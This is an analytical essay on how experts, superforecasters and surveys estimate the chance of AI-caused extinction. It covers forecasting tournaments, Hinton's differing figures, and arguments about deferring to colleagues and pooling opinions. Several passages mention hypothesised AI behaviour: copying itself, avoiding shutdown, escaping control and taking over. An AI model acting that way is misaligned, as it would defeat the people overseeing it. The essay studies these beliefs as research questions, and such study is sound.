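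The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so they paid bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted the other participants' forecasts. Those who best predicted the others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source. This is weak evidence that the lower probabilities are right. Most people imagine that others think roughly as they do, so anyone whose own view is near the middle of the group has an advantage in guessing the middle, whether or not the middle is right.

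Few participants changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were carefully weighing weak evidence about the distant future. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more when no result will soon prove them wrong. As support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts only for the long run, and overestimated how much risk other people would forecast. The first finding may not reflect bias, because a person who expects a sudden transformation in 2045 should make unremarkable forecasts for 2024.

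Participants gave more mundane explanations. In comments under the announcement, they described teams of a dozen people, mostly with anonymous usernames, who wrote hasty notes and took more than a week to reply. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast. The experts and superforecasters worked separately at first. Another participant recalled that by the time the two groups met, everyone had been working on the forecasts for months and nobody was required to post. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

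The experts weren't typical of their professions either. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One reader suggested that an expert who agrees to spend months debating human extinction with strangers is probably unusually open to strange ideas, whereas superforecasters enter such tournaments as an ordinary hobby. Nobody measured the participants' personalities, so this is a guess, but it fits the dropout rates.

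### Sceptics and worried experts, face to face

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and more time for each. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes two groups of eleven people. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned group were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other people in effective altruism. For eight weeks the participants read background material and argued, this time on video calls as well as in writing. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

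| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms human thinking in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI severely harms humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

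The concerned group put the odds of catastrophe at more than 300 times the sceptics' estimate at the start of the project and still about 200 times at the end. Many participants said something other than the project's arguments had changed their estimates.

Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle to agreement. But a reader noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's position left out the first point in that group's own summary, which was that survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. Yudkowsky and his critics disagree on the same point.

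The project's main task was to find "cruxes", questions that events would settle by 2030 and that would change people's estimates most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could do things like copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A yes would worry the sceptics, who wanted demonstrations rather than theory. A no would reassure the concerned group, because years of progress would have passed without the danger appearing. Even so, participants' answers implied that settling this question would on average close only about 5% of the distance between the two sides, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7. (That is an average over both possible answers, so a surprising one could do more.)

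AI's near-term effect on the economy and its progress on many individual abilities were weak cruxes. Apart from evaluations of dangerous abilities, the two sides mostly wanted to know different things. The most useful questions for the concerned group were about alignment research, while those for the sceptics were about lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power in harmful ways. A breakthrough in alignment could therefore reassure the concerned group without changing the sceptics' views.

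One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. That is reasonable for people who give weight to others' judgement. But if everyone in a group waits for everyone else, their views can stay the same for a long time and then change all at once.

The long-run answers explain more of the disagreement. The sceptics expected powerful AI this century, but they expected AI to replace humans as the main force in the world 405 years later than the concerned group did. Over a thousand years, the two groups' estimates of severe harm were close, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. "Severe harm" is much broader than existential catastrophe, though, since it includes a large fall in population and very low human well-being. Spread evenly over the thousand years, the sceptics' 30% would come to about 2.3% by 2100, roughly nineteen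 times the 0.12% they gave for existential catastrophe. So they must have thought that the coming decades are safer than later ones, that most of the harm would be milder than existential catastrophe, or both.

The two groups reached these answers from different starting points. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group began from what happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans came. Neither group can establish which precedent is the right one by studying language models. The concerned group also had more trust than the sceptics in arguments with several steps.

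In the discussion that followed, one reader argued that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade a group of smart people chosen for their forecasting record is a very strong sign against such an argument. He added that the worried side has more to lose by giving in, because if it is right, its members are among the most important people in history. Another reader thought the worried side needs long arguments simply because it is predicting something new. Both views of long arguments seem right. Predictions of unprecedented events have to rest on theory, and such theory deserves some suspicion. That is a reason to lower a 90% estimate, but it's hard to see how it justifies an estimate of one in a thousand.

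Superforecasters think a major AI disaster is likely, but they find it hard to believe that one would end humanity. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, the median superforecaster put the chance of such a disaster by 2050 at 70%, above the median expert's 62%.

### Tools and agents

The tournament's experts and the concerned group had mostly thought about AI risk before. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed people, many of whom hadn't. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 took part. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety. He asked how far they agreed with nine statements instead of asking for a probability.

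Field found that the answers fell into two clusters. People in the first cluster see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to agree that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. People in the second see advanced AI as an agent that could escape control. They expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself, and they think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

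The two sides of this split overlap. In the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These shares add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since a person can think the public debate exaggerates a danger that still deserves work.

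Field also asked how well people knew certain terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding shutdown. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. The paper's abstract describes the 21% as those who "had heard of" the idea, which overstates how unfamiliar people were with it. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of everyone else.

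Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting it. His data are consistent with this but don't strongly support it. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that people overstate catastrophic risk was only 0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. Worry could also lead to familiarity, because people who are already worried have a reason to read about alignment. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship that funded the study. They knew the terms and were worried, so they alone could produce much of the correlation.

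The survey's one experiment is some evidence against Field's explanation. Field randomly assigned participants to read a short text, either one of three warnings about technology or a magazine article on AI that didn't mention existential risk. The warnings produced no clear change in opinion. The texts were only a few pages long, so the result doesn't rule out that longer reading would persuade people. But the tournament's superforecasters were exposed to the arguments for months and barely changed their views.

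### What happens when the respondents are safety leaders

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 59 who let their answers be published gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. That median is 65 times the superforecasters' 0.38%, but the attendees' question was broader. It counted permanent disempowerment even if everyone lives, and it didn't specify AI as the cause. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

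Individual answers ran from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%, and nine respondents gave 70% or more. So surveying people who work on existential risk raises the whole distribution of estimates but doesn't produce agreement. Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher estimates, but the relationship was weak (a correlation of −0.25 between expected date and estimated risk).

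Critics objected to how the organisers chose the group. One said they had invited people partly because they shared a certain outlook, asked them to read memos by prominent people with that outlook, polled them, and presented the results as the views of AI safety leaders. He guessed that the group represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. A second critic named five schools of thought he considered distinct from the dominant one, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's and that of academic machine learning. Someone who had attended thought about half of the five were decently represented.

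One of the organisers accepted that the meeting selected for people concerned about existential risk, but doubted that the memos had much effect, since many attendees had formed their views earlier. The complaint about the memos also applies more to the survey's questions about which risks deserve more money than to the probability estimate, which most attendees had been discussing for years. The missing schools of thought could bias the figure in either direction, since more people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would probably raise it and more academics would probably lower it.

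People who thought the risk was 0.1% would mostly have chosen other careers, so the median estimate among those who stayed doesn't show how many capable people looked at the arguments and left unconvinced. It would still be odd to ignore people because they have spent their careers on the question.

### Who has been right so far?

Track records might settle the disagreement if argument can't. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scores the participants on 38 questions that had resolved by the middle of that year. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI.

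| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. On each question, the experts had given the actual outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters had. Multiplying the four ratios gives a factor of about 65 in the experts' favour, but this treats the questions as independent. All four outcomes came from the same surprise, that language models improved very fast, so the strength of the evidence is much closer to that of a single question.

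Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts did about equally well. The difference between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Members of the educated public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue.

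AI experts may have predicted AI progress better than superforecasters because people tend to expect a lot of the technology they work on, rather than because they understood AI better. Climate technology experts also expected faster progress in their field than superforecasters did, but they were further off on two questions. The median expert predicted that clean hydrogen would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts were also less accurate about how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air.

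These scores are weak evidence about who is right on the risk of a catastrophe by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk, and the most and least accurate quarters did not differ consistently in those estimates. The resolved AI questions also measure how fast AI improves, whereas the sceptics and the concerned group of 2023 mostly agreed that powerful AI was coming and disagreed about whether it would be lethal. Superforecasters built their reputations on questions about events up to about two years away, and nobody has tested them on forecasts anywhere near 78 years long.

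The underestimates still weaken the case for some of the low figures. A superforecaster who thought extinction unlikely mainly because AGI was unlikely before 2070 has lost part of that reason and should raise the estimate. But one who thought killing everybody would be hard even for a very capable AI has almost no new reason to do so.

Not all good forecasters give low figures. Samotsvety, a small team with an excellent record in forecasting contests, gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, assuming no other catastrophe came before the dangerous systems did. A takeover need not cause extinction, and only thirteen people contributed, but their estimate is closer to the concerned group's than to the sceptics'.

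The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%. If he has, that would be further evidence that the experts better judged the speed of AI progress, but it wouldn't test anyone's judgement about extinction.

### Are the numbers fit for policy?

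Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates that differ this much shouldn't be used to set public policy, though they don't object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise. (Arvind Narayanan is not the Prakash Narayanan who puts the risk at zero.) They start from the liberal democratic principle that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If two people announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, you would ask for their evidence before doing anything. A government that wants to restrict the release of AI models owes the same kind of explanation to the people the restriction would harm.

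An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from past accidents among similar drivers, but no past event resembles extinction from AI closely enough to be used this way. People have tried comparisons such as the extinction of animals and the industrial revolution, but these don't show whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal makes the related point that extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low risk, but only for today's systems.

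A forecaster might instead deduce the probability from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and can use physics to work out how often large ones occur and how much damage they do. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government.

The remaining way to estimate the risk is personal judgement, for which Narayanan and Kapoor cite the tournament's results. A high-end AI expert and a low-end superforecaster gave estimates that differed by at least a factor of a hundred, and their written reasons were the kind of speculation anyone might offer. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a forecaster's good record doesn't justify trusting their estimates of very rare events, because it can't be used to tell who is exaggerating.

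They imagine two forecasters. F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G calls a one-in-a-million event a 1% risk. Call this floor ε. Suppose the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then the two differ on only a fraction ε of events, and on those F's expected advantage under the logarithmic score (which grades a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability given to what happened) is also about ε. Averaged over all events, F leads by about ε². Luck makes the difference between their average scores after N events vary by about √(0.1/N), and F's lead becomes visible only once this is much smaller than ε²:

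N ~ 1/ε⁴ = 1/(0.01)⁴ = 100,000,000

Telling them apart would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts, or a trillion under the Brier score, which uses squared errors. This argument is sound, and it's a serious problem for anyone who wants to use forecasting contests to choose between 1% and 0.0001%. But it doesn't help with the dispute between 0.12% and 20%. A few dozen questions would expose people who routinely said 20% when they should have said 0.12%. A 20% estimate of extinction from AI can't be tested this way because the event is unique, which is the first objection again.

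Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People go into AI research partly because they believe it can change the world, and a high p(doom) can signal commitment in the AI safety community. Scoring rules may also raise estimates. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so someone with a wide range in mind does better to report a number near the top of it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge reasons for underestimation too, but set them aside because, they say, the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions.

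Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that with billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk seems to justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development. The difference between 1% and 0.01% therefore matters a great deal, but nobody can establish which is right. Officials also interpret the estimates very differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer forecasts of measurable things, such as AI's effect on jobs, and policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk.

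In a comment on the essay, Aryeh Englander asked how anyone can be sure that restrictions are unnecessary if nobody can estimate the risk. He agreed that policies should help even if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also help if it is high.

AI Impacts answers the broader argument by saying that governments can't avoid relying on guesses. A decision to rush a technology or to regulate it carefully is a bet on how large the benefits and harms will be. Where no trustworthy model exists, AI Impacts would rather have the guesses of many fairly well-informed people than the unstated guess of whichever official makes the decision. It doesn't recommend acting on the exact numbers, which it thinks should mostly prompt more careful study.

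In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) argues that critics who use words such as "negligible" are also making forecasts, only vaguer ones. She worked at the Forecasting Research Institute before joining the forecasting website Metaculus, so she has an interest in the matter. Forecasting can also be useful without a clear precedent. In December 2021, when newspapers were offering conflicting opinions about whether Russia would invade Ukraine, Metaculus users put the chance of an invasion before 2023 at 34%. Their estimate had risen to 70% two weeks before the invasion.

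Numbers also let other people check whether a set of beliefs is consistent, which is hard to do when every estimate is just "very unlikely". Hickman's own example shows this unintentionally. She imagines a sceptic who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million, and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day at 1%. If the attack happened, the sceptic would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand. These estimates are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of the attack times a one in a thousand chance of extinction after it is already one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's total.

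Such a check can catch inconsistency, but it can't show whether a consistent sceptic at 0.1% or a consistent pessimist at 20% is closer to the truth. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no current method can do that, and a government that cites "10%" as though it were an engineering estimate misleads people. Whether the government should therefore leave AI development alone depends on their assumption about the burden of proof. If only restrictions need justifying, developers can go ahead while the risk is uncertain. But building superintelligence would also impose a risk on people who never agreed to it, and by the same democratic principle they could ask its developers for an explanation.

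## Why did Geoffrey Hinton state a figure below his own estimate?

Geoffrey Hinton explained why he gives a lower figure in June 2024, when he took questions at METR, the organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. In the video, which METR put online, he said that he actually thought the existential threat was above 50%, but that he didn't say so "because there are other people who think it's less". He said a plausible figure that "takes into account the opinions of everybody I know" was about 10 to 20%. He added that we certainly have a good chance of surviving.

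Hinton gave both figures in the same answer about the same risk, so a difference in outcome or deadline is unlikely to explain the gap. He also gave the higher figure on camera, so he wasn't hiding it. The figure above 50% seems to have been his independent impression, based on the arguments as he sees them, and 10 to 20% seems to have been his all-things-considered estimate, after giving weight to people who disagree. He didn't use these terms himself.

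Another possibility is that Hinton still believed the higher number and gave the lower one because it was easier to defend. If he had fully taken his colleagues' opinions into account, he would think the risk was 10 to 20%, and it would be odd for him to say that he "actually" thinks it is above 50%. But people choose words loosely when they answer questions aloud, so his use of "actually" isn't conclusive.

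Others often quote only one of Hinton's two figures. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes only his "more than 50 percent." Press reports of his later interviews give only the lower figure.

### The same number for different claims

| Date | Interviewer | Hinton's figure | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
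| March 2023 | CBS | "not inconceivable" | AI wipes out humanity | – |
| June 2024 | METR | above 50%, but gives out 10–20% | "existential threat" | – |
| December 2024 | BBC Radio 4 | 10–20% | human extinction | 30 years |
| April 2025 | CBS | 10–20% | AI takes over | – |
| September 2026 | BBC Newsnight | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans | a decade |
| September 2026 | NDTV | 10–20% | catastrophic harm | – |
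| October 2026 | The Guardian | 10–20% | human extinction | the next few decades |

In the March 2023 interview, CBS asked Hinton to put a number on the chance of AI wiping out humanity. He laughed, said it was somewhere between zero and 100%, and then said that it was "not inconceivable" and "That's all I'll say" (transcribed in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*, 2023). The person who posted the transcript thought Hinton might have had a substantial figure in mind that he didn't want to state on the record. Fortune (2023) reported that Hinton had left Google by early May, specifically to share his concerns. According to DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*, he first gave a figure of about 10% that same year.

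In December 2024, The Guardian's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* (2024) presented Hinton's figure of 10–20% as an increase. It was higher than the 10% he gave in 2023, and Hinton replied "If anything" when the BBC's presenter pointed this out. But he had given METR the same range six months earlier, along with his figure above 50%. The headline described a change in what he told the public, although his beliefs may not have changed.

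By 2026 Hinton had given the same range for extinction, takeover and catastrophic harm. It would be a coincidence if all three were equally likely, so he probably isn't making a separate estimate for each. TechSpot reported that in April 2025 he called the figure "just a wild guess". He also described it as more of a gut feeling than a scientific estimate, according to NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*.

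In October 2026, Hinton told The Guardian that he wasn't predicting anything but wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen, DoNews reports. He compared the risk to a car with a 10% chance of rolling over, which nobody would get into. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that a number isn't scientific just because a scientist says it, according to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026). Hinton agrees that nobody can calculate the risk, but thinks this counts equally against Huang's confidence that there is almost none.

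Hinton's figure hardly changed between 2024 and September 2026, but the period it covers fell from thirty years to ten. If the risk were the same each year, his 2024 estimate of 10–20% over thirty years would come to about 3.5–7% over ten. The 10% within a decade that he called reasonable in 2026 is therefore a stronger claim, although it sounds weaker. 凤凰网科技's *AI教父”辛顿* (2026) quotes him as saying that he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less. He may expect the same total risk to arrive sooner.

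### The case for deferring to colleagues

Philosophers have long argued about what to do when an epistemic peer disagrees with you. *Epistemic modesty* (2017) starts with the simplest case, in which the other person is exactly as intelligent, rational and well informed as you and shares your basic assumptions. Philosophers with conciliatory views think you should move towards your peer's opinion, while those with steadfast views think you may keep your own.

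Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, argues that your own conviction should count for no more than that of any one peer. He imagines two equally good judges of trees, Adam and Beatrice, who have discussed all the evidence. Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice is 40% sure. An outsider who knows nothing about trees should say 60%, because he has no reason to favour either judge. Over thousands of such disagreements, he would be more accurate than someone who always leaned towards Adam. Adam and Beatrice also know that they are equally reliable, so Lewis thinks they should say 60% too.

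Adam's 80% already includes what he concluded from the leaves, which the outsider hasn't seen. If he moves to 60% and then adjusts upwards because the leaves look convincing, he counts the same evidence twice.

Averaging more people's guesses should reduce the error further. If their errors are independent, the average of ten guesses is typically off by about a third as much as a single guess, and the average of a hundred by about a tenth. But AI researchers read the same papers and talk to each other, so they may make the same mistakes. A hundred of them could provide much less information than a hundred independent observers.

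Lewis's argument applies to Hinton even though he is an expert, because many of the people who disagree with him are experts too. Finding his own arguments unusually powerful doesn't exempt him either, because Lewis's test is whether other experts change their minds once an argument is public. Hinton has been making his case since 2023, but the average estimate in AI Impacts' surveys rose only slightly between that year and late 2024, and the rise may have had other causes.

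The method also requires choosing whose opinions to count. Lewis gives the example of someone in the early 1940s who wanted to know whether vastly more powerful explosives were coming. Explosives experts would generally have said no, but Manhattan Project physicists would have said yes. For AI, deferring to superforecasters, machine-learning researchers or leaders in AI safety would produce very different figures. Hinton counted "everybody I know", and nobody else can tell whom that includes or how he weighted their opinions.

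His figures allow a rough guess at how much weight he gave his own estimate. Suppose that estimate was 50% and the others averaged 5%. A combined figure of 10% would then give his own estimate a ninth of the weight, and 20% would give it a third. In either case, he would be deferring a lot to the others for one of the most famous scientists in the field.

### The case for trusting your own reasoning

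Eliezer Yudkowsky argues against this kind of modesty in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*. In 1976, the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two ideal reasoners who start from the same assumptions can't go on disagreeing once each knows the other's opinion, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. Yudkowsky accepts this theorem, but points out that such reasoners agree because each follows all the evidence, including what the other believes, and not because they aim for consensus.

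In his view, people who take the modest approach ignore some of that evidence. A person who has practised making forecasts and studied common biases knows something about her own reliability. To be modest, she would have to set that knowledge aside and describe herself only as someone who thinks her methods are good, a description that fits every crackpot as well.

Yudkowsky once asked a man who defended deferring to other people's opinions why he didn't believe in God, since most people do. The man replied, "Just no." Yudkowsky argues that anyone who can say this about God is trusting his own judgement on that question, and needs to explain why he can't do so on others.

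Lewis puts the probability that God exists at about 10%. He mostly discounts the majority view because people don't form their religious beliefs independently. He also discounts philosophers of religion, most of whom believe in God, because believers may be more likely to choose that field. These adjustments are sensible, but they depend on his own judgement, and Lewis admits that the process begins to resemble the reasoning that modesty was supposed to replace. Hinton could adjust in the same way, for example by discounting researchers who have barely thought about extinction or safety researchers who chose their careers because they were worried.

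Applying modesty to itself also creates a problem. Lewis says only a minority of experts on the theory of knowledge hold conciliatory views, so a modest person should apparently defer to the majority and become less modest. He makes an exception for beliefs about modesty, and concedes that this is inelegant.

Yudkowsky thinks deference is sometimes right. He and his colleague Anna Salamon once disagreed about how to teach people to avoid the sunk cost fallacy. She wanted to find some volunteers and improvise, but he spent about two months on a script, which failed. He concluded that he should hesitate to disagree with Salamon, especially when she had heard his reasons and still thought he was wrong.

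Hinton would treat Yann LeCun's estimate differently under the two approaches. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, puts the risk below 0.01%. He argues that engineers will choose the objectives of AI systems. If Hinton finds this argument weak, he can give LeCun's estimate little weight under Yudkowsky's approach. Lewis would object that Hinton's own estimate already reflects how weak he finds the argument, so he can't also use that weakness as a reason to ignore LeCun.

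Neither side can show that its method works better for extinction, because nobody can compare track records on an event that happens at most once. Some deference still seems right, because if you put the risk at 60% and discover that equally informed people put it at 5%, your reasoning, or theirs, is less reliable than you thought. But it's hard to see why everyone who disagrees should get equal weight, whatever their reasons.

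### Two ways to average five opinions

Even someone who gives all her peers equal weight needs a rule for combining their probabilities, which is called opinion pooling. In an invented example, a researcher thinks the risk of extinction is 60%. Four colleagues, whom she considers her equals, put it at 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%. The plain average is:

(60 + 20 + 10 + 5 + 1) ÷ 5 = 96 ÷ 5 = 19.2%

She could instead average the log-odds. To get them, she would convert each probability p to odds, p ÷ (1 − p), and take the natural logarithm.

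| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 20% | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| 10% | 0.111 | −2.20 |
| 5% | 0.0526 | −2.94 |
| 1% | 0.0101 | −4.60 |

The log-odds add up to −10.72, and dividing by five gives an average of −2.14. Raising e (about 2.718) to that power converts the average back to odds of 0.117, and the probability is 0.117 ÷ 1.117, or about 10.5%. So she could report 10.5% or 19.2%, close to the two ends of Hinton's range, depending only on how she averages.

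The log-odds average is far more sensitive than the plain average to estimates near zero. If the colleague at 1% instead agreed with LeCun and said 0.01%, the plain average would fall only from 19.2% to 19.0%, while the log-odds average would fall from 10.5% to about 4.5%. A person who uses the log-odds average should therefore be fairly sure that her most confident colleague believes the figure he gives.

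Both rules make most sense when people are judging roughly the same evidence. Suppose two people start at 1% and each rises to 10% after learning of a different discovery. If the discoveries are independent, the two should settle on about 55% when they meet, not 10%, because each discovery multiplied the odds by eleven and together they multiply them by 121. Hinton's colleagues have mostly seen the same public arguments he has, so averaging is more reasonable in his case.

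### Counting deference twice

The researcher now has to tell the public something. Suppose she gives the plain average, 19.2%, while her colleagues each give their original estimates. A journalist who averages the five public figures gets:

(19.2 + 20 + 10 + 5 + 1) ÷ 5 = 55.2 ÷ 5 = 11.0%

The average has fallen from 19.2% to 11.0%, although nobody's independent impression has changed. Her colleagues' views now count twice, once in their own figures and again in hers. Each of their original estimates has 24% of the weight in the journalist's average, while hers has 4%. Anyone who defers to that average is almost ignoring one of the five experts, while believing that he gives them all equal weight. If everyone averaged log-odds instead, the average would fall from 10.5% to about 6.6%.

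Lewis describes the same problem. Beatrice raises her estimate from 40% to 60% after hearing Adam's 80%. Charlie also starts at 40%. He averages his own estimate with Adam's 80% and Beatrice's 60%, and gets 60%. If he had used Beatrice's original 40%, he would have got about 53%.

Deference can also push the public average up. If only the colleague at 1% moderated his figure, he would say 19.2% and the public average would rise to 22.8%. If all five moderated, the average would stay at 19.2%, but the public would see five identical numbers and might think five people had reached the same conclusion independently. The public average ends up too low only if people with high estimates defer more than people with low ones. Hinton and LeCun fit that pattern, since LeCun's figure is too low to be a plain average that gives Hinton's view any noticeable weight. But two people aren't enough to show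 whether other experts behave this way.

Lewis recommends keeping "credence by my lights" separate from "credence all things considered", which also takes other people's views into account. He thinks people should usually publish the first, so that others can combine it properly with other estimates, and use the second for their own decisions. Hinton mostly publishes the second. That may suit a viewer who hears him on the evening news and won't look up other estimates, because a figure that already allows for disagreement is a better guide if his colleagues deserve the weight he gives them. It doesn't suit anyone who lists his figure next to LeCun's, because Hinton has already adjusted his for his colleagues' views.

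### How candid is the lower figure?

Hinton was candid at METR, where he gave both numbers and explained the difference. His later answers are harder to judge because their honesty depends on what he believes after considering his colleagues' views. If he then puts the risk at 10–20%, that figure is an honest estimate of how likely catastrophe is, though it leaves out his own assessment of the arguments. If he still thinks the risk is above 50%, giving 10–20% as his own estimate is misleading, even if he does it out of respect for people who disagree.

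The evidence on this is mixed. In November 2026 he said that he didn't consider himself a doomer and that AI could lead to "a wonderful future", according to Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*. That fits 10–20% better than a figure above 50%, although some people use "doomer" only for those who think disaster is nearly certain. He also now calls 10–20% a gut feeling, whereas in 2024 his gut feeling seemed to be the higher number. Either his own estimate has fallen or he no longer distinguishes it from the lower figure when he speaks to the press. Fear for his job or reputation is unlikely to be the reason, since he has left Google and says he has a duty to use his reputation for this cause.

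Hinton's Newsnight answer is consistent with an estimate of 10% or a much higher one. NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) reports that the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, asked if he thought AI was more than 10% likely to wipe out humanity in the next ten years. He said that 10% seemed not unreasonable. A person whose own estimate was 60% could say this about a colleague's 10%. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that he also called it "very foolish" to put the risk at only 1%, but he didn't say whether his own estimate was above 10%.

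To be understood, Hinton would need to say something like: "Going by the arguments alone, I think it's more likely than not that AI will wipe us out this century. Many people I respect think the risk is much lower, and after allowing for that I'd say 10 to 20%." The outcome and deadline in this example are invented, because he gave METR no deadline and didn't define the "existential threat". He would also need to say whose opinions he had counted, so that listeners who already knew those people's estimates didn't count them again.

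Giving both numbers would take only a few more seconds in an interview, but he couldn't control how others quoted him afterwards. A headline would probably give the first number without the second, as the page on the book's website did with his answer to METR.

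## What social reasons do experts have for stating lower figures?

Hinton moved his figure towards those of his colleagues. Deferring to people who may be right is a reason to believe a lower number, but an expert can also have reasons to state one that have nothing to do with whether it is true. If she gives a high number, she might lose the respect of other scientists, the attention of officials or her job. However, people who describe these pressures mostly talk about leaving extinction out of a conversation, and much less often about changing a figure.

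### What a high figure can cost

People who work on AI risk have long worried about seeming ridiculous. *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* is a 2023 dialogue between Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, and OliviaJ, who had moved to Washington and was recommending AI policies to officials. Habryka recalls that for about five years, AI governance specialists were usually the loudest in telling others not to discuss existential risk in public. They feared it "would make us look like clowns and would poison the well". If they were right, a blunt statement also harms the speaker's colleagues, which gives them a reason to discourage it even if they agree with it.

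OliviaJ says she was often tempted to mention extinction only briefly and then talk about terrorists and bioweapons, so that officials would keep listening. She had heard secondhand of a congressional office that took someone less seriously after they brought up existential risk, and other staffers had told her, without giving examples, that the subject would be poorly received. She was sincerely worried about terrorists and bioweapons too, and those worries led more directly to the policies she was recommending, whereas it takes a long time to explain why an AI might take over.

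Eli Tyre noticed the same habit when he talked to people in AI policy while evaluating a grant. In a comment under Leahy and Alfour's *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), he says that many of them tell officials true things but leave out beliefs that sound too extreme. He guesses that many would also understate the risk of an AI takeover if someone asked them directly, though he says he has no specific evidence of this.

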